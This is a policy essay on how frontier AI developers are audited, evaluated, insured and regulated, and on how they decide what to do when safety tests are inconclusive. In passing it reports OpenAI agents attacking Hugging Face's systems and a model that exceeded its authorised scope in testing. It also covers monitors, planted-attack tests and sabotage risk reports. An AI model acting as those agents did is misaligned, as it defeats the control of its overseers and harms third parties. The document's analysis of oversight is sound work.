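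The Illinois audits will begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first counts as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the auditor must check each year whether the developer complied with the act and assess its internal controls for compliance. The developer hires and pays the auditor, but the fee can't depend on the result and the auditor can have no other financial interest in the company, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. The developer must give the auditor unredacted versions of what it publishes, according to Wilson Sonsini. It must also keep each full audit report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards (DLA Piper, 2026).

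These protections are sensible, but they mostly concern whether the auditor is honest and well informed. The act leaves the harder question, what a competent risk process looks like, to "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have such standards for company accounts and have revised them after scandals, because when a company collapses soon after a clean audit, investigators can work out what the auditor should have noticed. AI safety auditors have no comparable history. According to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*, a representative of TechNet, a technology industry group, objected while the bill was in committee that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. A legislator had earlier said that he could see nothing in the bill to stop his next-door neighbour from acting as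 an auditor, and later amendments set out who could do the work. Anthropic, one of the companies facing an audit, was among those whose suggestions shaped the amendments.

TechNet's objection is a good reason for Illinois or Congress to develop standards, but a weaker reason to do without audits. Much of an auditor's work would be factual, such as checking whether the company ran the tests it described. The objection is strongest for developers' thresholds. Auditors checking compliance would largely accept the developer's published framework, so a company with a lenient threshold could pass more easily than one with a strict threshold.

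Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the Illinois law also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns and to summarise the reports to their directors every quarter. An employee can use the channel to explain why they think a threshold is too high, reasoning that an auditor working through a compliance checklist might never hear.

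Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to test it, and order a developer to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model. It can also fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These evaluators don't depend on the developer for their jobs, which removes the main weakness of an auditor paid by the client. But the Commission must still decide whether a developer has adequately assessed and reduced "systemic" risks. Its code of practice gives officials more to check, but nobody has been able to test whether companies that follow the code have fewer catastrophes than companies that don't.

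### The auditor in the White House accord

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence at the White House on 29 September. Each also promises in it to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, who will assess whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended". The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reprints the wording.

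The company decides what its controls are intended to do. If it intends its monitor to catch only the crudest attempts to get help with a weapon, and the monitor catches them, the control is operating as intended. An auditor under the accord could therefore write a favourable report on a company whose whole plan was inadequate. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, although the signatories will meet regularly to develop standards. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, adds that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements.

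On 3 December, officials met the companies that had signed the accord, and CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* gives the dates they set. The companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the end of January. The auditors will therefore start work up to a month before the companies settle the minimum standards. They might use that month to influence the standards, but the companies they advise can replace them.

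The dates at least give outsiders something to check. Anyone can see in January whether a company has named an auditor, though it will be harder to see whether the company gave the auditor the test results that worried its own staff.

### Evaluators inside the laboratory

For a long time, outside testers usually received a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. Some of the most serious dangers may arise while a company uses a model internally, and some depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model, for example when its monitors don't cover all the places where it runs its agents. Apollo, which evaluates AI models for deceptive behaviour, observes that tests of a finished model could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier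 in development. Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it published this, so it had an interest in the conclusion, but the Hugging Face example doesn't depend on that interest.

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR staff employee-level access. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

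Most of Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and it needs the company's approval to publish. There is less outside evidence about this danger than about most others. Anthropic has said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after the review.

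Evaluators' freedom to publish matters more in frontier AI than in industries with a tested standard. A lift inspector need only issue a certificate, because engineers know how lifts fail and what the inspection has to cover. When an evaluator concludes that a model is safe enough to release, nobody can check the verdict against results, so readers have to judge the evidence and the reasoning. If a redaction removes the evidence, they can rely only on the evaluator's reputation. Reuters reported, in the article CNA carried, that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, though Anthropic later became more open. A person familiar with the laboratories' past dealings told the agency that information the companies consider valuable intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks.

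*An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) says evaluators need expertise and independence, among other things, and shouldn't hold equity in the company. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that the company compares its arrangement to bank supervision, and the comparison fits as far as access goes. But the government sends a bank's examiners, and the bank can't choose them or end their visit, while Anthropic chose its evaluator, METR. Bank supervisors have also seen many banks fail, including more than a hundred American ones in each of 2009 and 2010, and can compare what their examiners wrote with what went wrong. INPO's evaluators, who grade nuclear plants, could likewise compare their grades with each plant's record of breakdowns.

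METR can see inside more than one company, which many AI auditors will not be able to do. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce for a first phase of embedded evaluation. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026), a commentator who follows the industry closely, praises the choice of partners but thinks the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman had promised in September. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord. Even limited access to two developers would let METR compare them. It couldn't say that either was safe, but it could notice, for example, that one company's staff took a day to read alerts that the other's staff read in an hour. Confidentiality agreements may prevent METR from publishing such a comparison, but it could still ask the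 slower company to explain the delay.

### Insurers as judges

An insurer would have a stronger reason than an auditor to judge a developer correctly, because it would lose money if it judged wrongly. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (Trout, 2025) examines when this incentive makes firms safer. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, although it didn't fund the research.

A firm that can pass its losses to an insurer has less reason to avoid them, which economists call moral hazard. But the insurer can charge careless firms more, refuse to cover them, or insist on particular precautions. Insurance makes people safer only if the insurer's efforts outweigh the moral hazard. Trout thinks insurers have more room to improve safety when catastrophes hurt bystanders than when faulty products hurt customers, because customers already punish companies that sell bad products. He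 finds several reasons why AI developers might take too little care without insurance, including damages too large for them to pay, a race for market share, and overconfident founders.

He doubts that a useful insurance market will form by itself, because insurers usually exclude catastrophes and those that compete for customers may charge too little. He therefore favours a law requiring the major developers to insure specifically against catastrophic risks through one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, owned by its policyholders. The law would not let a developer meet the requirement with a pure captive, an insurer it owns that covers no one else.

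The insurer would still have to set a price. Suppose it offers $10 billion of cover to each of two developers, one with a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of causing a catastrophe and the other with a 1 per cent chance. The fair premiums, ignoring costs and profit, are $10 million and $100 million. If the insurer can't tell the developers apart, it will charge each about $55 million. The careful developer then overpays by $45 million, the careless one underpays by the same amount, and neither can lower its premium by improving.

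The insurer might instead offer discounts for particular precautions. A $20 million discount for requiring two employees to approve any copying of a model's weights would make sense if the rule cut the yearly chance of a catastrophe by 0.2 percentage points. The insurer would have no claims record from which to work out whether the true reduction was 0.2 points or 0.002. Car insurers learn what a precaution is worth from the accident records of millions of drivers, but an AI insurer would rely on the same expert opinions as everyone else.

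An insurer that mispriced the risk could still do some good. With $10 billion at stake, it would want to hire skilled inspectors, refuse cover to companies that hid things from them, and fund research into safeguards, all of which Trout lists among the tools insurers use. Limiting the policy to catastrophes would also help, because an insurer that covered everyday claims too would probably concentrate on those, where it could see its losses. But the insurer would lose $10 billion whether a catastrophe cost $10 billion or $10 trillion, so it would have little reason to value a small precaution against a total loss of human control more than the same precaution against a much smaller disaster.

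### Licensed private regulators

*Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) proposes regulatory markets to bring private money and innovation into oversight. The government would require each AI developer to buy regulatory services from a licensed private company. It would judge these private regulators by whether they achieve outcomes that it has set. Officials would need to know whether a private regulator's clients met the goals, but not how to supervise an AI company.

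Licensing competing private regulators could work well where the government can state an outcome and measure it. For self-driving cars, a city could set a maximum number of injuries per million miles and withdraw the licence of any regulator whose clients exceeded it. The regulators would then have a reason to find cheaper ways of keeping people safe.

If private regulators are judged by whether a catastrophe occurs, all of them will meet the standard for many years, including any that never inspect their clients. Developers would have reason to choose the cheapest and least demanding regulator, and the government would have no results to show that it was worse than the others. This is a more serious problem than clients ordinarily shopping for lenient auditors, because in a field like car safety, lenient regulators would eventually lose their licences over poor results.

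The government could instead set intermediate goals for private regulators. It might require that a client's monitor catch 95 per cent of planted attacks, or that a team of hired experts fail to steal a model's weights. The regulators could then compete over how to reach these targets. The scheme would reward work on security and monitoring, but whoever had the authority to set the threshold for a dangerous model would still have to rely on judgement.

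According to DLA Piper, a discussion draft from two members of Congress, one from each party, would have the government license and oversee independent verification organisations, which large frontier developers would hire to audit them. Licensing could keep out unqualified organisations, but the licensing agency would need some way to tell good verifiers from bad ones. It could test whether they find faults planted for the purpose.

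### Whether regulators know less than developers

People who want to leave risk management to developers argue that officials know no more than the companies, and usually less. Hadfield's account supports them on what governments know today. Developers build the most advanced models behind trade secrecy and confidentiality agreements, and university researchers can't reproduce them. Buyers can take apart a car or a medical device, but not a model that a company runs on its own computers. She writes that governments and the public mostly know what companies have chosen to tell them.

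She thinks law can correct this fault. In 2023, she and two colleagues proposed that developers register their most advanced models with the government and disclose how much computing power and data they used, which tests they ran, and what they knew about each model's capabilities and risks. The government would keep this information confidential and penalize companies that gave incomplete or false answers. It would also penalize businesses that bought access to an unregistered model, so a developer that did not register would lose customers.

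A registry would give officials some knowledge that no developer has, even if they understood no single model better than its developer does. Suppose one company discloses that its model can help design a dangerous virus, a capability its rivals haven't tested for. Each rival knows only its own models, but the government could see that several similar models might have the same capability and suspend their registration until someone had checked.

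The meat plants give further reason to doubt that firms always know best. Outside reviewers found that 42 of the 47 plants hadn't fully analysed their own hazards. Some managers may have missed a hazard, and others may have known about it but left it out because the remedy was expensive. Either way, trained outsiders could see gaps in plans written by people who worked in the plants every day. AI has had one similar case, in which Hugging Face reported the attack on its systems before OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible.

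In June 2026, President Trump signed an order on advanced AI and cybersecurity that gave American officials some access of their own. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that it asks developers for a month of access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft. A month is enough to run many tests, and government experts could combine the results with secret intelligence. But Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) describes the scheme as a voluntary framework centred on cybersecurity and national security, so developers can decline.

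## What developers do when the evidence of danger is inconclusive

Outsiders seldom have enough evidence to say that a developer's risk process is adequate, so they must rely partly on the developer's judgement. Developers are often unsure too. The most direct evidence on whether to trust them with hidden risks is how they have acted when their own tests were inconclusive.

### Why the default matters

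A developer that can't tell whether a model is dangerous needs a rule for what to do. It can assume the model is dangerous until it has ruled that out, or carry on until somebody has shown that the model is dangerous.

When tests can't settle whether a model is dangerous, a developer's decision to strengthen safeguards can depend on its rule for acting under uncertainty. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that its new model could substantially help a novice make a biological weapon, and no test it can run before release would move that estimate below 10 per cent or above 30. It will strengthen its safeguards if its rule is to do so unless the chance is below 5 per cent, but not if its rule is to do so only when the chance is above 50 per cent.

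Which rule makes sense depends on what the precaution costs and how much harm it would prevent. If stricter safeguards cost $40 million and would prevent $1 billion of expected harm from a dangerous model, society gains from them whenever the chance of danger is above 4 per cent. A delay that costs $300 million and prevents the same harm is worthwhile only above 30 per cent, so someone who puts the chance at 20 per cent can reasonably want the safeguards without the delay. If the delay would prevent $10 billion of harm, it is worthwhile above 3 per cent.

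The default also affects whether a developer tries to find out if a model is dangerous. A developer that must pay for safeguards until it shows that the model is safe could save $40 million by running a good test. If it can carry on until somebody shows danger, a good test can only cost it money, which is the incentive not to look that Coglianese and Lazer described. But if the default is very expensive, such as a $300 million delay whenever the developer is unsure, the developer will be tempted to claim more certainty than it has.

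### Stricter safeguards without proof

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under AI Safety Level 3, a stricter set of safeguards than it had used for any earlier model. Anthropic said it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed them. Its safety framework at the time, the Responsible Scaling Policy, required these safeguards for any model that had reached a capability threshold, and also for any model that the company hadn't shown to be far enough below one.

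The safeguards included automatic filters that screened conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic also introduced more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data could leave the computers that held the model's weights. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic had started preparing these protections although its previous model didn't need them, because it expected a later one might. It reserved the right to remove them if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

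OpenAI made a similar choice in July 2025. Its framework ranks dangerous capabilities as High or Critical, and it treated ChatGPT agent, which could use a computer on a person's behalf, as High for biology. In the system card, the safety document published with the product, OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In February 2026, it treated a programming model as High for cybersecurity, again as a precaution, according to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*.

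These decisions suggest that developers do not ignore every danger that nobody can prove. The companies spent money on safeguards, and the filters blocked some legitimate questions from customers. But in all three cases the developer released the model. The stricter safeguards changed the conditions under which it was sold, and Anthropic later described the burden on its operations as reasonable.

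### Pauses and a withheld release

Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* that on 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level of cybersecurity risk, which none of its models had reached before. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stronger controls. On 18 August it announced that it had stopped some of its training for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*.

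OpenAI classified Astra as Critical on 1 September and began releasing it to selected customers two days later, less than four weeks after the "cannot rule out" statement. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that the company planned to limit the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers.

The company went further with the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, and shelved a public release planned for October after the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do in internal tests. The Wall Street Journal made this public on 28 September, and Reuters summarised its report in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*. This is the clearest case of a developer giving up a launch, but the evidence was less ambiguous than in the earlier cases because the testers had seen the model misbehave.

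### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic's earlier policy implied that it would stop training or releasing models if it couldn't keep their risks at an acceptable level. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, replaced that pledge with two lists. The first sets out what the company will do whatever its rivals do, such as keeping the Opus 4 safeguards or better ones. The second sets out what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do, which the company says it can't commit to doing on its own. It includes making a "strong argument" that a powerful model won't make a catastrophe significantly more likely, and protecting model weights well enough to stop very capable thieves.

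Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change, the first of which concerned measurement. The company had expected that when a model crossed one of its thresholds, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act. Instead it was in a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the passes weren't strong evidence that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

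The second reason was that governments had moved slowly on AI safety and become more interested in competitiveness. The third was that no company could meet the highest standards alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged that protection against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". In the policy, the company argued that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

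The measurement problem explains why the thresholds persuaded nobody, but not why Anthropic chose to continue. A company that can't tell whether a model is dangerous could also wait. The argument for continuing depends on competition, and in particular on the belief that a cautious company does more good at the frontier than behind it. That belief may be correct, but it is convenient for the company, and nobody has tested it.

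A further reason concerns honesty. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), Williams and Freund, researchers at the research organisation GovAI, explain that the old policy gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a high threshold, because that would have triggered very costly safeguards or a pause. The company has admitted to this temptation.

On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) announced that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed a threshold for automating the work of a junior AI researcher. It added that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective assessments than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, which its policy required only for models that had crossed the threshold. Two weeks later, Version 3.0 of the policy removed that threshold and kept only a much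 higher one, for models that could double the pace of AI progress. The timing is consistent with Anthropic replacing a measure that no longer worked, but also with it removing a threshold it was about to cross.

### How doubt works under the new policy

Anthropic still promises to delay a model in two circumstances. If it has built an extremely capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, it will hold the model back until it can make a strong argument for safety. It will also delay if it can't make that argument but has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can. Otherwise it may pause but doesn't have to.

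| What Anthropic can't tell | Before February 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a model could help novices make biological weapons | Apply the stricter safeguards | Keep those safeguards or better ones |
| Whether it can stop state-backed thieves from stealing a much more capable model | Pause, unless a rival is going ahead without similar protection | Assess the risk in public, and go ahead if it judges the benefits greater |
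| Whether it has a clear lead over its rivals | Keep to its safeguards | Go ahead if it chooses |

The last row matters most because a company can rarely be certain what its rivals are about to release. Anthropic's old policy required a reason to lower its safeguards, whereas the new one binds the company to delay only if it has clear evidence about other companies.

Anthropic promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months explaining why it thinks the benefits of its models justify their risks. If it goes ahead with a high-risk model largely because rivals pose similar risks anyway, its board and an outside trust that oversees the company must both approve. It also publishes safety goals, which it describes as targets it will grade itself against, not hard commitments. In April it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling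 Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, still has an appendix of commitments that depend on competitors.

### What the critics say

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), thinks Anthropic was right to announce the change openly but broke promises that people had relied on. He quotes Oliver Habryka, who recalls more than a dozen occasions on which Anthropic employees told him that the policy bound the company. When an outsider complained that the original policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, a senior researcher at the company replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic hadn't read the policy.

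Defenders can point out that earlier versions of Anthropic's policy had an escape clause. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, and from 2024 it could lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones. Mowshowitz answers that the clause applied when another developer had gone first and Anthropic would add little to the danger. Anthropic is now allowed to be the first to reach a dangerous capability, provided its rivals are close behind.

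Habryka also thinks the old policy was unworkable and that abandoning it was right. He still wants the company to face consequences for breaking a promise, even if keeping it would have been a mistake, because otherwise nobody can rely on its next promise. Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, defended the change, writing that the company had misjudged how policy and coordination would develop, but that the new commitments "do still have some heft" and include more information about risks that outsiders can verify.

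Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026) quotes METR's policy director, Chris Painter, who reviewed an early draft and told TIME that Anthropic seemed to be moving into "triage mode" because methods of assessing risk weren't keeping up with capabilities. AI Safety Newsletter's *Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security* (2026) concludes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all lack a robust commitment not to release models they judge highly dangerous.

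Williams and Freund's view was negative at first but became more favourable. They think dropping the pledge makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, because breaking it would have hurt the company's reputation. This worries them less than it worries some other critics, since they already doubted that Anthropic would pause and the escape clause had always made the pledge conditional. They prefer an honest policy to one a company would abandon under pressure, and they think it important that the new reports cover some models used only inside the company. Their main worry is that other developers will copy the weaker commitments without the reports. Eleven other companies had published frameworks since Anthropic's first one, many of them modelled on it.

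If Williams and Freund are right that Anthropic was unlikely to pause anyway, dropping the pledge reduced safety less than it might seem. But it would also mean that the most important promise in the best-known voluntary framework had limited force even before Anthropic withdrew it, which is bad news for anyone who relies on such frameworks. Mowshowitz has promised to say publicly that he misjudged the company if it ever seriously hurts itself by pausing for a long time.

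### Restraint after an incident

Developers took the less burdensome precautions before any public accident. Anthropic and OpenAI tightened their safeguards in 2025, when nobody had reported a biological attack carried out with an AI model's help. OpenAI's pauses and its decision to withhold a release all came after its agents attacked Hugging Face, when journalists, senators and other companies were watching. Meta's delay of its Muse model over safety concerns may be an exception.

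People who trust developers can say that OpenAI acted responsibly, because a company that learns its agents are harder to control than it thought ought to stop and fix them. People who distrust self-regulation can say that OpenAI slowed down when carelessness had become visible, as Lenox's account of outside pressure predicts. Supporters of inspection can say that if restraint depends on someone watching, the government should make sure that someone always is. The order of events doesn't show which of them is right, because the incidents gave OpenAI new information and damaged its reputation at the same time.

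A costly pause with no incident beforehand would be better evidence of good motives, especially if the company hadn't publicised it. Outsiders would seldom hear of such a pause, and they seldom hear when a developer releases a model despite doubts about it. Suppose a developer faces 20 doubtful decisions in a year and chooses caution in six. If it announces those six and only one of the others, the public sees caution in 86 per cent of cases, when the true figure is 30 per cent. The public can also underestimate a company's caution, since the company may quietly cancel a model to avoid alarming its investors.

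*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) rates the accountability of voluntary laboratory commitments as "failing", partly because outsiders know only what the companies choose to disclose. Rost cautions that the ratings are one analyst's judgement. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a partial remedy that doesn't require a company to reveal its technology. Each developer would publish how many important decisions it recorded, how many were challenged, how many changed as a result and how many it stopped. They consider the number changed the most informative, and they call a power to stop a system "a claim, not a fact" if nobody has used or tested that power.

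Those counts would supply the missing total in the example above, but the company would still choose which decisions were important enough to record. Anthropic's Risk Reports do something similar for decisions to go ahead, which the company has to explain. Reports from several developers would let outsiders compare how they handle doubt.

### Caution or evidence first in public policy

Governments face the same choice of default. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which about 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio prepared for governments, calls it the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may adopt rules that prove useless or unnecessary. One that waits for strong evidence may be too late to prevent a danger that arrives suddenly. The report points to two ways of easing the dilemma, which match the two defaults. Some schemes trigger safeguards when new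 evidence of risk appears, and others require developers to show that a model is safe before they release it.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that demanding strong evidence before regulating would lead governments to neglect the catastrophic outcomes that are hardest to observe. The available evidence on AI is skewed because companies choose what to disclose, and because familiar, easily measured harms are simpler to study than unprecedented ones. Calls for more research can also delay regulation, which was part of their purpose when the tobacco industry made them in the 1960s and the fossil fuel industry in the 1980s. Casper and colleagues want the first rules to produce evidence, for example by requiring developers to register models and report incidents, and by protecting whistleblowers.

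Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, make the opposing case in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They argue that a democratic government shouldn't limit what people may do because of dangers that nobody can estimate. Forecasters can usually draw on past cases or a well-tested theory, but they have neither for human extinction caused by AI. Their estimates therefore rest on personal judgement, and experts' numbers differ enormously. Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that would be useful even if the risk turned out to be negligible.

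A company can correct mistakes in its safety rules quickly, while a legislature might take years. Anthropic's history gives this argument some support. In 2023 it made an early ability of models to copy themselves and operate independently a trigger for stricter safeguards, but a year later it decided that the level of ability it had chosen didn't call for them. It also changed its testing interval from three months to six after finding that the shorter interval made its staff rush.

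The two sides disagree less about rules that gather information than about whether a government should stop a release while the evidence is unclear. Registration and incident reporting would be useful even if the catastrophic risks proved small, so they meet much of Narayanan and Kapoor's test. For some dangers, better evidence may never settle whether a release should be stopped. Tests can't prove that a model lacks a capability, as Rost notes, so a rule that blocks a model until its developer rules out danger might block it forever. A rule that applies only once danger is proven might never take effect, since each model may be obsolete before the studies of it are complete.

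Anthropic said it might later remove its safeguards for Opus 4. Nine months later, it still couldn't say whether its models needed them, and it promised to keep them. Keeping them despite this uncertainty was tolerable because they were fairly cheap. A government that blocked a model worth billions of dollars would find it much harder to go that long without settling whether the block was necessary.
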